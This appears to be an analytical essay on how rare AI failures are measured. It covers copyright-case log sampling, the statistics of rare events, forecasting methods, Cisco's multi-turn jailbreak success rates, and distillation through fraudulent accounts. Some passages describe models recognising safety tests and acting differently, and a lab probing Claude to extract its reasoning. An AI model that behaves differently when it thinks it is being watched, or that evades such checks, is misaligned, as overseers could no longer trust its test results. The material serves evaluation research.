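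OpenAI may have taken its figure from its own records. The News Plaintiffs (2026), the Times and other publishers with similar lawsuits, allege that OpenAI searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the complaint. If so, the tester probably used the API rather than the ChatGPT website, so the exhibit is mainly evidence about the model.

### Ten examples, two rates

Suppose a tester publishes ten transcripts in which a chatbot recites a newspaper article. The chatbot's failure rate was 100% if she made ten attempts, but 0.02% if she made 50,000. Either way, the transcripts prove that the failure can happen, and they look the same to a reader.

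One investigation can produce both figures. The tester might spend 49,990 attempts looking for a wording that works, then use it successfully on ten articles in a row. The 0.02% success rate across all the attempts roughly indicates how hard the weakness was to find, but the 100% rate across the last ten is a better guide to what happens once other people know the wording.

If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 99,000, the 100 examples in Exhibit J amount to between 0.1% and 0.5% of the attempts. The true success rate could be higher, because the newspaper's lawyers may have left out weaker successes. The seriousness of the finding also depends on how the tester spread the attempts across articles. Trying 100 articles 500 times each and getting one copy of each would be a much more serious finding than trying 50,000 articles once each and getting copies of 100, though the success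 rate per attempt is 0.2% in both cases.

The choice of articles matters too, because models tend to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data. OpenAI said that virtually all the passages in Exhibit J already appeared on multiple public websites. A hundred widely copied articles are a poor guide to the rest of the 6,030,928 that the Times is suing over, a figure reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

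### What a probing report should state

A report on probing should give the total number of attempts, including abandoned ones, and define what counted as an attempt and as a success. Exploratory attempts belong in the total but should also be listed separately, because they serve a different purpose from the final test. The authors may print the first ten successes, a random ten or the worst ten, for example, but they should say how they chose them.

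Readers also need the prompts (unless, like GAO's, they are too dangerous to publish), the dates, the product and version, whether the messages went through the website or the API, and any settings the testers changed.

For the furniture shop, most of this fits in a few lines: "From 3 to 5 March, one tester opened 10,000 new chats on the shop's website and sent each of 40 wordings in 250 of them. The chatbot offered half price in 100 chats. The three transcripts below are the first three successes. The appendix lists every wording."

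The report should also name whoever paid for the work. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs withdrew a study they had cited in October 2026, after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without saying so. Funding gives readers a reason to ask about unreported attempts, even though it doesn't make a result wrong.

Lawyers preparing a case have little incentive to disclose failed attempts, and US law generally lets them keep much of their preparatory work confidential. An exhibit like this one is an argument written for a judge, who can order further disclosure, while newspaper readers who see the same examples cannot.

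### When one success is enough

The number of attempts matters little to one part of the Times's case, the claim that GPT-4 had memorised articles. A single long copy is enough to show that it had memorised an article, because a model cannot write several paragraphs of a particular article by luck, however many times somebody asks. The number would matter more for a match of six or seven words, because 50,000 attempts would create many chances for a coincidence.

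One success can also be enough to show a safety problem. At the API prices in the first section, 50,000 short conversations cost about $2,800. That is far too much to pay for a newspaper article but little for working instructions for a weapon, and a script can send the messages unattended. A company that knows its chatbot gives such instructions once in 50,000 attempts should fix the problem.

The Times also claims that ChatGPT competes with its journalism, and the number of attempts matters a great deal to that claim. If each article took 500 attempts, a reader who typed one message a minute would need over eight hours to get round the paywall once. OpenAI wrote that "normal people" do not use its products in this way, much as Meta had called the Wall Street Journal's tests "manufactured". Exhibit J is not evidence against OpenAI's statement, because none of its examples came from ordinary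 users.

### Asking for 20 million private conversations

The publishers asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out what ordinary users had received. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties had agreed to, ended that duty in the autumn.

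The publishers requested a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It then resisted handing over all 20 million. In its November appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or between 200 and 1,200, might be relevant to the case. It proposed to search the sample for the publishers' text and hand over only the matches.

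Judge Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, the court reasoned that even conversations without copied text are relevant to fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. One test of fair use is the effect on the market for the original work, so a conversation in which ChatGPT summarises the day's news could be relevant even if it copies nothing.

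The court accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found them sufficiently protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting who could see the material. Stein wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

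Removing identifying details proved difficult. The News Plaintiffs say that the version OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang called the data "unusable" and put the number of affected logs at 15.4 million, which is an average of over 1,200 redactions per conversation. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version the following month.

### Twenty-four copies

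OpenAI presented the results in September 2026, when it asked Judge Stein to rule in its favour without a trial. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), so they are one side's account:

| Evidence | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | 20 million | 24 verbatim copies |
| OpenAI's prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | Over 68,000 replies | No copies |
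| OpenAI's adversarial prompts about 19 works | Over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of the text |
| The publishers' attempts to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of the works |

The four results measure different things, though all of them look small. The 2.3% is an average over 19 works, so it could mean that a little of every work leaked, or that 44% of one work leaked and none of the other 18. The 2.6% is a share of works. If the same upper limit applied to the Times's six million articles, up to about 157,000 of them could be partially copied. The publishers' experts used non-public models and special API settings, so their result is weak evidence about the ChatGPT website.

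The 24 copies are the best evidence about ordinary use. They give a rate of 1.2 per million conversations. If the copies occurred independently, 24 is consistent with an expected count of about 15 to 36, so the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. A sample of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly have contained no copies.

Even at a rate as low as 1.2 copies per million conversations, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 copies. The sample of 20 million conversations is still small for detecting an event that happens once in 100 million. By the formula in the first section, the chance of seeing such an event at least once is only 18%.

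The rate also depends on how often people ask for anything like a news article. If the 24 copies are among the 200 to 1,200 conversations that OpenAI considered potentially relevant, copying occurred in 2% to 12% of those conversations. This comparison is rough because the two figures may come from searches that used different rules.

Someone also has to decide how long a match must be to count. The longest copies mentioned in OpenAI's brief are 29 and 43 words, and the 29-word copy would not have met the 50-token minimum that Nasr and colleagues used. A search for exact matches misses close paraphrases, which are part of the publishers' complaint.

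According to the brief, the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. But the rate for The Intercept, a news site, is 0.000002%, which would be 0.4 of a conversation in 20 million. The expert must have used another denominator, perhaps a larger set of logs or a count of single messages. The brief does not state it, so readers cannot properly compare this rate with the others.

### The conversations that are missing

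A random sample represents only the conversations it was drawn from. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs as evidence. They accuse the company of deleting billions of conversations and replacing about a tenth of the logs they had selected. They also say the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, when it can copy from an article it has just opened.

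The replacements alone are unlikely to explain the low rate of copying. Suppose the missing two million conversations contained copies ten times as often as the others. The expert would then have found about 46 copies instead of 24, and the rate would still be only 0.00023%. For the overall rate to reach one copy per 10,000 conversations, the rate in the missing conversations would have to be over 800 times the rate in the others.

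The deletions could be more serious. People who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall may be more likely than other users to delete their conversations. Judge Wang raised a similar possibility at a hearing in January 2025, according to the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). If such users did delete their conversations at a higher rate, a sample of the surviving ones would understate the copying, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this.

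The sample also covers two years of changes to ChatGPT. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Separate rates from before and after the filter would be more informative than an average because they could show whether the filter worked.

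The publishers' request to exclude the sample still seems to be pending. The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on the main question, whether the training was fair use, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) reported. The news organisations have urged the judge not to find that it was. Stein had not ruled by 2 November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

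### How many conversations does anyone need to read?

Test prompts avoid exposing users' conversations, but they reflect the tester's idea of what to ask. Logs contain what people actually asked and received, but those people never agreed to take part in a study or a lawsuit. Removing names and addresses doesn't always protect them, because someone who describes an illness, a job and a divorce in one conversation may still be recognisable. Removing everything that might identify a person produces the kind of data that Judge Wang called unusable.

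Logs also cannot replace tests of safeguards, because they contain no evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to an attack that no one in the sample tried. But no one can tell from 250 million test prompts how many readers have cancelled a subscription.

Users could have lost much less privacy, because the publishers' two questions need samples of very different sizes. Counting rare copies takes millions of conversations, but software can search them, and nobody has to read the ones that don't match. Measuring how often people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper takes human judgement but far fewer conversations. If 5% of conversations were of that kind, a random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the share to within about 0.4 percentage points.

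OpenAI's proposal to hand over only the matches would have answered the first question but not the second. The publishers would also have had to trust a search run by their opponent. A neutral expert could have searched all 20 million conversations on OpenAI's computers, then given both sides the matches and a random 10,000 of the rest. People could then have read at most 0.1% of the sample.

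## Predicting rare failures from a limited number of tests

It took 20 million real conversations to find 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text. A company about to release a new model has no real conversations to search, and outside testers rarely have access to any. Both must use a few hundred or a few thousand tests to predict what will happen in millions of conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to predict failures that have not yet appeared in any test.

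### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the furniture shop's tester holds 300 independent conversations and never gets a half-price offer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the result less than 5% likely, which gives an upper limit for n clean tests:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a chatbot completes n test conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 conversations without a failure, the limit is 1%. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 conversations without a failure only about once in 20 tries.

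Stricter claims need far more tests. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 clean conversations, which would cost $16,800 at the API prices in the first section. For 1 in 10 million, she would need 30 million conversations and nearly $1.7 million.

Now suppose the chatbot has a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal it is:

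1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%

If a chatbot fails once in 100,000 conversations, about 99 out of 100 testers who each run 1,000 conversations would see no failures. Across 10 million customer conversations, however, we would expect 100 failures (10,000,000 × 0.00001). A tester with 1,000 clean results could not rule out 30,000, because the rule of three gives her an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. A hundred failures might be tolerable for a large retailer if each one sold a table too cheaply, but would be disastrous if each one gave a user working instructions for a weapon.

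### Learning from near misses

The rule of three counts all conversations without a failure equally, although some prompts are much more likely than others to produce one. If a tester sends two prompts 1,000 times each, one may never produce the failure and the other may produce it three times. If the tester sent each prompt only once, both would probably look safe. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the failure.

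They rank the prompts by this probability and look at the ten highest. The best of 100,000 prompts will probably work more often than the best of 1,000, and the team found that the improvement follows a fairly regular pattern:

−log(probability for the best of n prompts) ≈ K × n^(−d)

The researchers fit K and d to the ten highest results. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the left-hand side by the same factor. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a river might rise in a flood worse than any on record.

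For example, the furniture shop's tester tries 1,000 wordings many times each. The tenth best, which represents the top 1 in 100, works 0.1% of the time, and the best works 1% of the time. With logarithms to base 10, the left-hand side falls from 3 to 2, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds:

| Number of wordings | −log of the best probability | How often the best wording works |
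|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

Trying each of her 1,000 wordings once would probably have produced no cheap tables. According to the forecast, if customers try 100,000 wordings, one of them may work about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single reply. This is the formula from the first section, except that every prompt has its own probability:

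chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

They found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt works often, because many small risks add up.

A developer can apply the method much more cheaply than an outsider. For most of their experiments, the researchers chose one specific harmful answer and read its probability from the model's calculations, which took a single pass per prompt. An outsider using the shop's website sees only finished replies, so by the rule of three she would need about 3,000 tries to distinguish a wording that works 0.1% of the time from one that never works. For 1,000 wordings, that is 3 million conversations, or $168,000. She could save a lot by dropping unpromising wordings early, as the researchers suggest, but sending 100,000 different wordings once each would cost only $5,600.

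### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts asking for help with each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In related tests, they predicted the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries. They extrapolated across up to three orders of magnitude.

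The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the team used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the results. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

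However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, such as one in a billion instead of one in a million. Such errors matter little to a small shop but a great deal to a company that answers billions of queries.

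In a smaller experiment, the team sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword as a success. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, which is encouraging, although a reply can contain the keyword and still be useless.

Because the method relies on the ten highest results, a few lucky or unlucky prompts can distort its forecast. In the furniture example, if the best wording worked 2% of the time instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 wordings would rise from 13% to 29%. At 0.5%, it would fall to 4%. Fitting all ten results reduces this error but does not remove it.

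Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They did not test what happens when the source changes, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model. GAO's investigators adapted in this way. Jones and colleagues did not check any forecast at the scale of millions or billions of queries, where companies need forecasts most.

### Searching where failures are likely

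A tester can also make rare failures easier to measure by testing the riskiest conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 2% of the shop's conversations involve haggling. A random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 200 of them. Instead, the tester examines 5,000 haggling conversations and 5,000 others. She finds 50 failures in the first group and none in the second, then weights each group by its real share:

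overall rate = (0.02 × 1%) + (0.98 × 0%) = 0.02%

She now has a good estimate of the failure rate when customers haggle. But by the rule of three, the failure rate in the other group could still be as high as 0.06% after 5,000 conversations without a failure. Since that group makes up 98% of the traffic, the failures she missed could outnumber those she found by nearly three to one. The correction works well only if she also tested enough of the supposedly safe conversations.

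In a 2026 project on extremely reliable models, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that failures on sets of school maths problems were systematic, not random. By concentrating on problems where failure was likely, they needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than with uniform sampling. This pattern helps testers who know where to look, but it is a problem for anyone relying on the rule of three, because 300 tests can all miss the weak spot.

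Other researchers look for ways to estimate very small probabilities with less computation. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used a deliberately simple case, comparing ways to estimate how often a model would produce one particular rare token across many artificial prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a form of weighted sampling to estimate the chance that a single given prompt leads to a harmful reply. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) starts with a related model that fails often, measures how failures become rarer in versions closer to the real one, and extends the trend. This needed up to 30 times fewer samples than testing the real model directly. These methods could reduce the computation needed for Jones and colleagues' approach, but none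 of them predicts which prompts real people will send.

### A million prompts from the wrong source

More tests reduce only one part of the error in an estimated failure rate:

total error = sampling error + (true rate on test prompts − true rate in real use)

Using 100 times as many prompts cuts the sampling error to about a tenth, but it doesn't change the difference between the failure rate on test prompts and the rate on real customers' messages. Suppose a model writes a million polite, grammatical requests for discounts, and the shop's chatbot fails on 0.1% of them, with a margin of error of about 0.006 percentage points. If real customers write in fragments and paste in old order emails, and the chatbot fails on 0.5% of their messages, the test's estimate is too low by a factor of five despite its small margin of error.

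Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limit. Their 100,000 prompts about each substance came from one model following one general instruction, so the forecasts apply to many more prompts of the same kind. A person trying a different approach could find a much more effective prompt, or thousands of curious users could ask much milder questions.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to solve this problem with users' own messages. They took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. They then had an unreleased model write the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. They analysed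 about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The method was good at predicting which problems would become more or less common. When a problem's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. On the types of problem where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests, the forecast was right 92% of the time and the existing tests were right 54% of the time. The existing tests also used real prompts, but OpenAI had selected prompts that had caused trouble before, which made the tests less informative about ordinary use.

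Predicting the rates was harder. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. Most forecasts in the study were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate, but the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The worst forecast was for a problem in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test system and the live one, and estimate that a perfect copy of the live system would have kept every error to about 2.5-fold.

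The same AI grader produced both the forecast and the measured rate, so their agreement does not prove that either is correct. If the grader overlooks a certain kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release. The method also replays only one reply, so it cannot show what happens when a frustrated user tries again.

The researchers also left out business customers, Temporary Chats and people who do not allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Like the deleted conversations in the New York Times case, these may be where people discussed things they wanted to hide. OpenAI is right to respect these choices, but as a result it knows least about some of its most sensitive conversations.

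Outsiders cannot access ChatGPT's records, so the team repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had given people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. These modest results suggest that an independent tester can roughly estimate ordinary failure rates without invading anyone's privacy. However, WildChat's users knew that others might read their messages, so they may have avoided embarrassing subjects.

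Williams and colleagues point out that even replaying a million real conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones, within a factor of 2.6.

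These figures show that a model can spot a test when asked to look for one, but they don't measure how often it does so unprompted. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning and found explicit remarks about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests of misbehaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also react to a clue without mentioning it, so the true effect is uncertain. Nevertheless, OpenAI reports on its alignment research blog that such awareness has influenced the results of some safety tests.

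Telling a model that it is talking to real users doesn't stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. A model may behave unusually well because it recognises a safety test or, as the paper's title suggests, misbehave because that is what the researchers seem to want.

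In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes between suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings. Real users also make odd requests, so if an odd request makes a model suspect a test, it will do so in real use too, and the test result may still be a fair guide. The problem is clues that exist only in the test, such as a fake file system. To separate the two, the institute collected records of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

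A test on a public website is harder for the chatbot to recognize, because the setting is real and only the messages can reveal that it is a test. A tester who types like a customer probably gives fewer clues than a script that sends 10,000 neat variations of one question, though this depends on how carefully the script is written.

### Cisco's 88%

On 27 July 2026, the news site The Next Web reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. The headline, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), also reported attack success rates of up to 88%. A reader could easily conclude that 88% of attempts to get such information succeed within five turns.

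The two numbers almost certainly come from different tests. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes the five-turn test, which the Wall Street Journal had reported, and gives no success rate. The 88% matches a result that Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, had published for Cisco two months earlier, and which Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covered at the time. It belongs to one version of Grok, which was not among the three chatbots in the July story. Cisco tested 15 models, including these:

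| Model | Success rate, single message | Success rate, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved its rate. The 88% is also an average over many subjects, so it is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons. Conley and Chang tested the models without the instructions and filters added to a finished product. They included deliberately difficult prompts, and they warn against using the results to estimate how common such failures are in real life.

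Chang told Help Net Security that "real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal". That is a good argument for testing whole conversations, but the table does not isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker with several turns can begin with the best single message, so extra turns should not reduce the chance of success. Yet the success rate against Nova 2 Lite fell from 34% to 8%, so the two tests must have differed in other ways, such as the requests or the method of counting. Those differences may also explain part of GPT-5.4's ninefold increase.

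Counting attacks rather than conversations can by itself change the result a great deal. Cisco counted an average of 4.8 attacks in each conversation and reported the share of attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published rate could mean that about 11% of conversations contained a successful attack, if the successes were clustered, or about 54%, if they were spread out as widely as possible.

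### What makes two success rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, but AI researchers have compared the best result from hundreds of attempts with the result of a single attempt.

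The choice of prompts can violate the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of attack methods. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the prompts on the first attempt, without any tricks. But one of these prompts asked for tips on adult dating apps, and only one of ten prompts about politics clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such a list may only mean that the model answers harmless questions.

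Automated judges cause a subtler problem, because the same judge can make different mistakes on different chatbots. The researchers give an example in which two systems both fail in exactly half of the tests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It nevertheless reports a failure rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The formula for measured rates in the first section shows how this can happen:

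system A: (0.76 × 50%) + (0.16 × 50%) = 46%

system B: (0.90 × 50%) + (0.30 × 50%) = 60%

The judge catches 76% of A's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies. For B, the figures are 90% and 30%. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that AI judges favour text generated by their own model.

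People can correct for these errors if they check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each chatbot. The sample gives an estimate of both error rates, and rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − share of safe replies wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of failures caught − share of safe replies wrongly flagged)

The corrected failure rate is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%, for A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), also 50%, for B. The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare, because most of the flagged replies are then false alarms. People have to read every flagged reply and search some of the unflagged ones for failures the judge missed.

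## Mass querying through fake accounts and the limits providers set

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through mass querying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies wanted Claude's best answers, unlike the testers in earlier sections, who were looking for bad ones. But a provider sees only the traffic, and heavy scripted testing can look much like copying.

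### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objected because the three companies had no permission and hid who they were. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. According to Anthropic, such companies use proxy services that resell access to AI models and spread the requests over many accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the service opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those from unrelated customers.

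None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, which did not respond to questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was a widely adopted technique. Anthropic agrees that the technique is widely adopted, so his point does not settle whether the accounts were fraudulent.

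The counts come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot check, and the company used them to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic itself for training Claude on lyrics without a licence. Caixin Global (2026) reported that three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, had also accused six Chinese companies, including the original three and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

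In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven companies, including SenseTime. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

### What the provider sees

An episode in Anthropic's September report gives good reason to treat scripted tests with suspicion. A lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to make it reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then used the successful ones in a larger copying campaign. A safety researcher who wanted to know which techniques got past Claude's safeguards might run almost the same experiment, and Anthropic could hardly distinguish the researcher from the lab by the requests alone.

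The number of queries doesn't distinguish them either. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are fewer than the 214,271 attempts in the Crucible data. The news publishers' experts sent OpenAI's models over 250 million prompts for their lawsuit, far more than Alibaba's total for three months.

Prompts used to copy a model can also look like prompts used to test one. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as automated testers do when they use one model to judge another. Anthropic's example of a copier's prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, is harmless on its own. It became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

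The other warning signs included shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Ten university researchers would show all these signs if they divided a list of prompts between them, paid with the department's card and started their scripts at the same hour, even though they were only sharing the work.

Testers could explain that they are researchers, but people trying to copy a model could make the same claim. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programs and start-up schemes, and it tightened its checks on all three. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Music Business Worldwide reports that OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about copying too. This sharing makes it harder for a banned copier to move to another provider, but if one provider mistakes a tester for a copier,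 others could repeat the mistake.

Anthropic's accounts of the campaigns do not state how many innocent customers its systems flagged. A made-up example shows why the number could be large. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. Its software catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

copiers flagged: 1,000 × 90% = 900

innocent customers flagged: 999,000 × 0.1% = 999

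Of the 1,899 flagged accounts, 999 are innocent, which is more than half. At ten minutes each, checking all the flagged accounts would take one person about 317 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. Testers would probably be heavily over-represented among the innocent accounts, because they behave so unlike ordinary customers.

Investigating suspicious traffic can also expose the private information of people who never dealt with the provider. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Some of these requests contained internal company code and live passwords. Staff who investigate such an account may read private material from people who thought they were using a different chatbot.

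### Why a cap on each account hurts honest testers more

A provider can limit how many messages an account sends, but this works poorly against someone with thousands of accounts. The table compares some of Anthropic's figures with a test in which a script sends 10,000 five-message conversations from one account in a day. The averages are rough because not every account was active every day.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
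|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Scripted test | 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 50,000 |

An account that sends 26 messages a day could belong to any frequent user. Even on Alibaba's peak day, the average account sent a message only every 100 seconds or so, not much faster than GAO's investigators. A tester who registers one account under her own name stands out far more.

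With a cap of 100 messages a day, she would need 500 days to finish. The same cap would not have affected the average Alibaba account in the first row. On the peak day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500, but a proxy service can supply more accounts, an option that an honest tester doesn't have.

This is why Anthropic tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require customers to prove their identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. An identity check is inconvenient, but a tester with a real name and employer should pass it more easily than a fake customer. It therefore burdens honest people less than a low cap does, unless the tester needs to stay anonymous, as GAO's investigators did.

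Some defences against copying restrict research even when the provider doesn't suspect the researcher of copying. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI searched their models' reasoning for remarks about being tested, which an outsider cannot do with a summary. Since Claude Fable 5.1, users with new API accounts also cannot alter the instructions or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation. To see whether changing one early message changes a later answer, a tester may have to rerun the conversation from the start, and random variation between runs would make the effect harder to detect.

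### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT and the API

A provider's contract can forbid a test that its software would allow. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, cover individuals' use of ChatGPT outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which have separate terms. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same version in October.

OpenAI's terms say users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Read literally, this covers a script that sends harmless exam questions to ChatGPT's website and saves the answers. The rule makes no exception for research.

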